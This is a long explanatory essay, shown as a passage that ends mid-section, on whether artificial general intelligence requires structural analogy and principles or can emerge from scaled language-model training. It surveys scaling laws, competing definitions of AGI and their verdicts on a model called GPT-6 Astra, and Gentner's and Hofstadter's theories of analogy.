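# Does artificial general intelligence need human-like analogy and principles, or can it come from scaled next-token prediction?

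## What exactly is in dispute?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies build their chatbots on LLMs, which people now also use to write software, solve mathematics problems and operate other programs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Some researchers think that enough training in prediction, followed by further training, will produce AGI. Others think that general intelligence depends on two abilities that such training does not supply. One is structural analogy, which means matching two unlike cases by the relations among their parts. The other is compressing experience into principles, which are short rules from which many cases follow, including cases nobody has met yet.

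In February 2026 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called LLMs a dead end on the path to AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may look back on his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the moment when AGI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported his remark alongside the doubts of outside evaluators. The two men disagree partly because AGI has no agreed definition. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported. But much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "next-token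 prediction", which people use for quite different things.

### How a language model learns

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, pieces that are often a whole short word and sometimes only part of one. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Take the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the", and suppose that a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/2, "sofa" 1/4 and "moon" 1/1024 (the numbers are invented). The training program looks up which token the original writer used and scores the model on that token alone. The score is a penalty called the loss:

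loss = −log₂ p(next token | preceding text)

The vertical bar means "given". If the writer put "mat", the loss is 1 bit; if "sofa", 2 bits; if "moon", 10 bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the loss slightly smaller.

Pretraining repeats this procedure over a very large body of text. In an interview described in Chinese in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), LeCun puts the typical amount at about 20 trillion tokens and estimates that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text already contains them. The formula has no term for meaning, analogy or principles. The loss is the same whether a model worked out the next word from a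 rule or reproduced it from a similar sentence, and researchers disagree about whether a model can reach a very low loss without finding the rules.

What made pretraining so attractive to companies was its predictability. As developers add parameters, data and computation, the average loss falls along a smooth curve, a regularity known as a scaling law. A common form is a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

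Here C is the amount of computation, a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements, and L∞ is the loss that no predictor could remove, because people's next words are never wholly predictable. With an invented exponent of b = 0.05, ten times the computation leaves about 89% of the removable loss, and a hundred times leaves about 79%. The loss falls steadily, but each step takes a multiple of the computation used for the last. The curve forecasts only the loss, which isn't enough to tell which problems a model will be able to solve, let alone whether anyone should call it AGI.

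In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies could put money into larger training runs at low risk because they knew they would get something back. He thinks that age is ending. The supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, though he agrees it would make some difference. This is his judgement, and he offered no measurement to support it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more optimistic in April 2026. He said scaling still brings gains, if somewhat smaller ones than at the start, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

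Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader judges good. In the basic version that Sutskever described to Patel, the model works on a problem for thousands of steps or more before proposing a solution, and the grader's score for that solution is the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until then. Sutskever expects developers to speed this up with value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends.

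Models trained this way to write out intermediate steps before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Reinforcement learning matters to the whole argument because it favours whatever leads to a good score, which may include a line of reasoning that no human ever wrote down, whereas pretraining favours what a human writer would probably have put next. Sutskever added, citing what he had read on Twitter, that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Even if that is true, models do not necessarily learn more from reinforcement learning, since by his account each long attempt yields rather little learning.

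### Three meanings of "scaled next-token prediction"

"Scaled next-token prediction" can mean pretraining alone, any system that produces output one token at a time regardless of how it was trained, or the whole current training process, including reinforcement learning. An argument that works for one of these meanings often fails for another.

Scaling laws of the kind above describe only pretraining. So does the claim by François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (*Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, 2025). LeCun's best-known calculation is narrower still, covering only pretraining on text. He said in February 2026 that public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, and concluded that text alone cannot produce human-level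 intelligence. Even if that is correct, it doesn't directly apply to a model that also trains on images and video, or that learns by acting in simulated environments.

Results on one test show how much training after pretraining can change a model's performance. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay on an AI safety forum, reported that LLMs did badly at classic problems of rearranging coloured blocks, and that even the largest scored almost zero once researchers disguised the wording. OpenAI's later reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better on both versions. The essay's author added a note saying this should make readers significantly more inclined to think LLMs are capable of general reasoning, and also conceded that the disguised wording conflicted with normal English usage, which partly explained the original failure. The earlier result was sound evidence about the models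 of the day but a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning could improve them.

Knowing that a model produces one token at a time tells us little about how it arrives at each token, just as knowing that a person types one character at a time tells us little about what they were thinking. *LLM Generality* cites a mathematical proof that the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, is capable of general reasoning if it can write out intermediate steps, but cautions that training may never lead a model to use that capacity.

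In a June 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun argued that written-out reasoning only helps a model find the text that sounds most like a good plan. Real planning, he said, requires a world model, an internal representation used to predict how an action will change the world. If he is right, reasoning models have the same defect as their predecessors, and more training of the same kind will not fix it.

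When people say that LLMs have already reached AGI, or soon will, they nearly always mean the whole recipe. This sense is the most useful for forecasting but also the hardest to define, because the recipe keeps changing. Sutskever remarked that if someone finds a different way to train models, it becomes ambiguous whether to call the result scaling or just a use of the available computers. A prediction that the current recipe will reach AGI needs a date and a list of ingredients, because someone who counts every new ingredient as part of the recipe cannot be proved wrong.

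### Three claims that people run together

The case against LLMs usually sounds like a single thesis, but it contains at least three:

- **Necessity:** every general intelligence must use structural analogy and principles.
- **Human-likeness:** it must do so in the way humans do.
- **Impossibility:** next-token training cannot produce this.

Someone can accept the necessity claim but reject the impossibility claim because they think a model trained on enough text will find principles. LeCun comes close to the reverse. He objects that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions, and this objection would hold even if AGI did not need analogy. The argument that LLMs will fall short of AGI because they lack analogy and principles depends on both claims. It does not depend on human-likeness, which would matter only if a model found principles through a process unlike ours and a critic wanted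 to disqualify it for that reason.

GPT-6 Astra shows why it helps to separate the claims. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that while playing unfamiliar games, the model recorded their rules and objects in a compact notation of its own. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He has some reason to, but one system's success with symbolic notes does not prove that every general intelligence needs them. Astra also writes its notes in tokens, which counts against the claim that a system that outputs one token at a time cannot be generally intelligent. This does not settle whether pretraining alone could have produced the behaviour, and Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the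 system works. He regards the robustness of the ability as the key open question.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. Hassabis told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that large foundation models (broadly trained models, including LLMs) will certainly be a key component of AGI and may be the only one, though he guesses that one or two big breakthroughs are still missing. LeCun's proposed design keeps an LLM for language and adds a world model and a planner around it. In October 2026, after Astra's release, he again granted that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics but denied that the next breakthrough will come from them, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). They disagree mostly about whether the missing part will be added to present systems or replace them as the central component.

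Defenders of LLMs reject human-likeness as a requirement for AGI. In a comment that *Nature* published in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current LLMs already are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they reason that no individual human is perfect or universally skilled, that the brain is only one of many possible designs, and that any standard by which individual humans count as general also includes LLMs. Critics rarely insist on human-likeness either. Hassabis, quoted in Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, measures AGI by whether a system can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. This standard concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. Sutskever says that models generalise far worse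 than people, but he takes people as proof that better learning is possible, which doesn't imply that a machine must copy them.

According to *LLM Generality*, Chollet held in 2024 that the LLM approach was fundamentally incapable of general reasoning, but his 2025 statement is about pretraining. The Decoder's report on a 2025 talk describes him as treating abstraction as central to the future of AI. In April 2026 he said that any rapid improvement on the newest ARC test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The position of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist known for her work on analogy, is less clear. Her essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, opens with a question the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski asked in 2023: if LLMs do not have human intelligence, what kind do they have? In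 the table, a dash means the statement listed gives no clear answer.

| Who | Statement | Necessity | Human-likeness | Impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Chollet, 2025; Semafor, April 2026 | Leans towards it | — | Doubts pretraining alone |
| LeCun | Hindustan Times, February 2026; 鉅亨網, June 2026; IT之家, October 2026 | Requires world models; does not mention analogy | — | Accepts, written-out reasoning included |
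| Marcus | Marcus, September 2026 | Favours symbolic world models | — | Open after Astra |
| Mitchell | Opening of her essay in The Yale Review | — | — | — |
| Sutskever | Patel, November 2025 | — | — | Doubts that more scale is enough |
| Hassabis | Kantrowitz, January 2026; Business Standard, February 2026 | — | — | Rejects "dead end"; expects one or two breakthroughs |
| Chen and colleagues | Johnson, on their comment of February 2026 | — | Rejects | Rejects |

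Forecasts of AGI depend on the last column. *LLM Generality* argued that if LLMs have a fundamental limit that tools cannot work around, AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away, and that if they have no such limit, extending the present trend becomes a much more plausible way to forecast. In February 2026, Hassabis predicted AGI in five to eight years. By October he had shortened that to two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). A forecast that short leaves little time for such a breakthrough.

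## What counts as general intelligence?

Whether Hassabis's forecast comes true depends on the definition of AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

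Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) that calling a machine AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies four things: which tasks the machine must do, how much each task counts, what counts as doing it well, and how much computation, data, time and outside help the machine may use. Defining AGI as the ability to do "anything a human can do" leaves all four open, since humans differ widely and work with different tools. If AGI had to solve "any problem at all", no machine could qualify, because no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. The main definitions in use specify the four things in very different ways.

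### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the broadest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score a machine by how much reward it can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which reacts to the actions. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward stays finite.
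- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed reference computer.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and it is impossible to average over infinitely many things while counting them all equally. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. To use invented figures, a perfect performance in an environment that takes a 5-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one in an environment that takes a 15-bit program.

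Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that apply Occam's razor correctly. An agent that guesses the simplest rule consistent with what it has seen will tend to do well where the weights are largest. Their definition therefore favours a machine that finds principles, but it doesn't require one, because the formula includes only rewards and complexities, not how the agent works inside. A machine that earned the same rewards by looking up stored answers in an enormous table would get the same score.

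*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections. Almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. The score also depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching computers changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. The measure is also of little use for testing. Its top scorer, AIXI, is an idealised agent, and no program can calculate K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

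### Efficiency in learning

Chollet objects to measuring performance alone. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can produce high skill at any task in a system that generalises hardly at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he therefore defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (the data or practice it received) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks depart from what it has already met). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reduces this to a rough ratio:

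intelligence = speed of acquiring skill ÷ experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed

Suppose two programs know nothing about a new board game and reach the same standard, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree, with no natural threshold. Chollet recommends comparing machines and humans that start with similar prior knowledge, and he built his ARC puzzles to do so.

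For language models, the difficulty is in the ratio's denominator. A model may learn a new puzzle from three examples in its prompt, which looks very efficient if we ignore the trillions of tokens it read in pretraining. A defender could argue that pretraining corresponds to what evolution and schooling give a person, but Chollet's definition counts priors as well as experience, so the data must be included either way. There is also no agreed figure for what evolution built into humans. The definition captures what many critics of LLMs care about, but turning it into a number for a particular model would require contestable choices about how to count priors and experience.

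*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people mean by the word. A doctor who learned slowly but now diagnoses rare diseases better than anyone else also seems intelligent.

### Comparison with people

Most proposals intended for actual use compare machines with human performance. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Levels of AGI, which rates a system's performance separately from the breadth of its abilities and sets the performance levels by human percentiles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the group placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and had found no public system that reached the next, "Competent AGI", which is closest to most earlier uses of the term AGI.

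Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, have since described how to measure general intelligence. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tasks, many for each faculty, under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. A system above the median in all ten could match at least half the sample in each. The profiles published so far are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate, with large gaps in learning,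 attention, metacognition and social cognition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus, defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It scores real models on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points out of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results.

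| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on the 2025 scores, and notes that the ten abilities omit six physical or sensory ones that psychologists recognise in humans. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs.

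The abilities at the centre of the dispute over LLMs count for little in this framework. Induction, which it describes as discovering the rules behind a phenomenon, is worth four points out of 100, and GPT-5 got two. Adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone, is worth one, and GPT-5 got none. A model could score zero on both and still reach 95, although a model that couldn't find rules would presumably lose points elsewhere too.

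Adding up the points also lets high scores hide a complete failure in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this its main objection and proposes recalculating the total under a range of assumptions about how far one ability can compensate for another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of its ten scores) is zero because one of the scores is zero.

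The Burnell and Hendrycks frameworks look similar but would treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that create an illusion of generality, such as using a very long prompt in place of lasting memory or a search engine in place of reliable recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on the harness around it, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A model that keeps good notes might therefore be credited with memory under the Burnell framework but not under the Hendrycks one.

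### Economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers the tasks people pay for, weighted by their economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a financial test, which defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This objection applies less to the charter's definition, since no phone outperforms people at most jobs, but the charter leaves open whether the work includes physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

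Small changes to an economic definition can move a forecast by decades. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, 2047 is the median date for machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The even-odds date for the full automation of labour is 2116. The 69-year gap may seem surprising, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

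### A common factor behind the scores

Psychologists who study human intelligence use "general" in another sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single common factor, g, to explain this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern among language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

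He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores are missing, because early models were never tested on the later benchmarks and companies stopped reporting results on the older ones. His main analysis therefore covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

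To extract the factor, Krakauer rescaled the benchmarks to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models. This sum would account for 100% of the variation if the five benchmarks were perfectly correlated, and about 20% if they were unrelated. It accounted for 90%, well above the 40–60% typical of human tests.

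Part of that figure arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time, the share fell to 77%. He also compared models within the same period, and found that the common factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, it fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64% once reasoning models appeared, but the last figure comes from only four models. He attributes the decline to companies beginning to specialise in reasoning, code and tools, after all following the same approach of larger models and more data. He saw signs of a second factor, separating long reasoning from broad recall, but could not confirm it statistically.

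The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence that the factor exists. Krakauer argues that time cannot explain the decline, because models from the same period are only months apart. But his first period lasts about thirteen months and his second about six, and he estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year. Some of the earlier 92% may therefore be the same inflation that he removed from the overall figure. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. This left models less room to differ on the easier tests, which tends to weaken correlations.

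Even a solid decline would be weak evidence about whether AGI is near. Krakauer holds that progress towards AGI should appear as a single factor explaining more and more of the variation. But the factor describes how models differ, and it can't show how capable any of them is. If every company released a model that could do everything, their scores would differ only by noise, and the common factor would disappear even though AGI had arrived. The study does give a reason to distrust inferences from one ability to another. When scores on all the tests rise and fall together, a high mathematics score is good evidence of programming skill, but that evidence weakens as companies specialise.

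### Are humans general?

Comparing machines with people is a sensible test of generality only if people are general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) argue that they aren't. They say evolution tuned humans for a narrow set of tasks that mattered to survival, and that we fail to notice because we can't see our own blind spots. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess has turned out to be much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good only compared with other humans, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best for every problem.

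Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious, and that even if it were true, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

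They are right about the limits, but the theorem supports their argument less than it seems to, because it counts all possible problems equally, including the vast majority that contain no pattern to learn. Some learners can do better than others almost everywhere in a world where simple regularities are common, as Legg and Hutter assume in their weighting. Most people also use "general" more loosely, to mean broad rather than unlimited, as in "general store". Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it fits the ordinary use of the word.

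Their practical point is stronger. If human abilities are an accident of evolution, then matching them is an odd goal for a whole field, and "human-like" is a poor substitute for "general". They would instead aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also do what we can't, and they would measure it by how quickly it adapts. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are important, so their proposal also has the problem of choosing tasks.

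### The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

Astra can work out and write down the rules of unfamiliar games, but this has not settled whether it is AGI. Goertzel, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, finds that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI already arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet.

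| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Meets it | Handles open-ended requests in language |
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict possible | A score with no pass mark, which nobody can calculate |
| Chollet | Undecided | Learns new games, but only after enormous training; nobody has an agreed way to count it |
| Morris and colleagues | "Emerging" met; "Competent" undecided | Their published ratings predate Astra |
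| Burnell and colleagues | Undecided | Needs tests and human baselines for all ten faculties |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably fails | No published score; a zero for memory storage would cap it at 90 |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Needs evidence on most paid work, done with little supervision |

"Probably fails" is a judgement based on GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories and Hassabis's statement in February 2026 that current systems still lacked continual learning. Both predate Astra, and a good result for Astra on a memory test would change that judgement. Goertzel's observation about speed counts in Astra's favour under OpenAI's definition, since doing the same work faster is worth money, but it would not persuade Bach.

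Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim was supported only under a definition based on performance. It was not supported under definitions like those of Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet, and the economic definitions could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He selected and scored the definitions by himself and says that others need to repeat the exercise.

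Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on what Astra can do and how much text it was trained on, and still disagree about whether it is AGI. That disagreement is about words, and the one about whether humans are general mostly is too, so more testing won't resolve either. Aguilera Briones adds that such disputes persist because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, so people who define it are also saying which achievements they value. Companies and governments may still have to settle on a definition if a contract or law depends on it.

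Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments can settle them. Researchers can find out whether Astra still has a skill weeks after learning it, how many attempts it needs at an unfamiliar game compared with a person, and how much of a given job it can finish unsupervised. They can also test whether its notes work as well as memory, although whether the notes should count as memory is a question of definition.

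Whether general intelligence needs analogy and principles is also a question of fact under these definitions, because none of them requires either one. Burnell and colleagues say they assess what a system can do and remain neutral about how it does it. Defending the claim that both are necessary therefore means showing that no machine could achieve such breadth, or learn so efficiently, by other means.

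## What is analogical and principle-based intelligence, and must every general intelligence have it?

Psychologists had an exact theory of analogy long before LLMs existed. In *Structure-Mapping*, Dedre Gentner (1983) defined an analogy as a claim that relations which normally hold in one domain, the base, also hold in another, the target. She wanted to explain why people ignore most of what they know about the base when they interpret an analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and their difference in size doesn't matter. Similarly, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

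### Mapping the solar system onto the atom

Gentner sorts knowledge by its form:

- An attribute describes one thing: YELLOW (sun).
- A relation links two or more things: REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun).
- A higher-order relation links other statements: CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)].

To interpret an analogy, a person pairs up the objects, drops their attributes and tries to keep the relations between them. Relations that belong to an interconnected system take priority over isolated ones, a rule that Gentner calls the systematicity principle. Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system, which pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet.

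| Solar system | Atom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DISTANCE (sun, planet) | DISTANCE (nucleus, electron) | Kept |
| ATTRACTIVE FORCE (sun, planet) | ATTRACTIVE FORCE (nucleus, electron) | Kept |
| REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun) | REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus) | Kept |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN (sun, planet) | MORE MASSIVE THAN (nucleus, electron) | Kept |
| HOTTER THAN (sun, planet) | None | Dropped: an isolated relation |
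| YELLOW (sun) | None | Dropped: an attribute |

HOTTER THAN and MORE MASSIVE THAN have the same form, so form alone can't explain why people keep one and drop the other. The difference is that physical law ties mass to the other three relations:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

Here F is the force between the sun and the planet, G is a constant, R is the distance between them, and m and a are the mass and acceleration of each. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and circles the heavier one. If the planet outweighed the sun, the sun would circle the planet. The atom obeys an equation of the same form, with electric charges in place of masses in the first expression. Temperature appears in neither equation. Gentner assumes only that people sense, however vaguely, that force, mass and motion depend on one another, not that they know the equations.

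A mapping produces guesses, which may be wrong. For example, physicists later gave up the idea that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Gentner et al. point out in *The Journal of the Learning Sciences* that an analogy can supply a whole system of inferences about a new domain, and that a theory of analogy therefore needs a natural limit on what people will infer.

The same theory covers principles. The statement "The hydrogen atom is a central force system" keeps the relations in the table but replaces the sun and planet with a "central object" and a "peripheral object". Gentner sees a continuum between analogies and general laws, in which an analogy turns into the application of an abstraction as the objects in the base become more like variables. A principle is then an analogy without its particular objects, which is why people who think general intelligence needs one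 usually think it needs the other.

Gentner and two colleagues later turned the theory into a computer program, the structure-mapping engine. Programs like it start from descriptions already written as attributes and relations. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that whoever writes the description has already decided what matters in the situation, and he thinks that decision is the central part of analogy.

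### Analogy as the whole of thought

Hofstadter's own claim is much broader. In *Presidential Lectures*, he calls every concept a tightly packed bundle of analogies and describes thinking as leaping by analogy from one bundle to another. He argues that even recognising something requires an analogy, because no new instance of a category is identical to the old ones. His best example is the word "shadow". A mountain range casts a rain shadow, a tree leaves a patch of bare grass that someone could call a snow shadow, and a young swimmer may live in the shadow of a mother who swam in the Olympics. His research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, does not distinguish between a concept and the memory of a single event.

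The claim that general intelligence needs analogy is almost trivially true under a definition this broad. Even an ordinary image classifier would count as making analogies, because it matches each new picture to a category whose members all differ. Hofstadter acknowledges that his view may be overly ambitious. Gentner's narrower definition is more useful here because a machine could fail to meet it.

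For most of his career Hofstadter thought it would take hundreds of years before computers came anywhere near the fluidity of a human mind. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He was especially surprised that signals in an LLM travel through the network in only one direction, since he would never have expected deep thinking from such a design. Perhaps, he said, the human mind is less complex than he had imagined. (The one-way pass produces a single token, which the model then reads back in before it computes the next, so there is a loop in the process as a whole.)

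But Hofstadter also called it a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023). In 2025 he told John Horgan, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he was still frightened by all of today's AI and its momentum. By November 2025 he was saying that current AI research "confirms a lot of my ideas", in a New Yorker essay by James Somers that the blog post *The case for AI thinking* (2025) excerpts.

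In these statements, he does not give up the idea that analogy is the core of cognition. He changed his mind about which machines might think fluidly, and how soon. His testimony is some evidence because the new systems contradicted his public predictions, but he reports a reaction to them and did not test whether they make analogies.

Hofstadter's idea about self-reference has fared worse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that many readers came away from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* thinking the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. He concludes, in a passage that John Clark (2026) quotes in *Douglas Hofstadter, LLMs and self-referentiality*, that recent progress has vindicated prediction and compression instead. Somers's essay similarly defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen,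 according to Cal Newport's *When it Comes to AI*.

### Two kinds of abstraction

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet proposes the "kaleidoscope hypothesis" that everything in the world recombines a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning", even though the world looks endlessly new, much as a kaleidoscope makes countless patterns from a few glass beads. He defines intelligence as extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them on the fly to model a new situation. For example, a person from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might describe it by analogy as a loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings.

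He thinks abstractions arise through two kinds of analogy. The first is analogy by similarity. Someone who finds many beetles in the garden will group them by likeness, form a rough prototype of each group, and compare the next beetle with the prototypes to guess whether it bites. This kind of analogy is fast and approximate, underlies perception and intuition, and needs a lot of experience to become reliable. The second kind depends on finding exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two functions perform the same steps on different data and writes one general function to replace both. It is slower, underlies reasoning and planning, and can work from as few as two examples.

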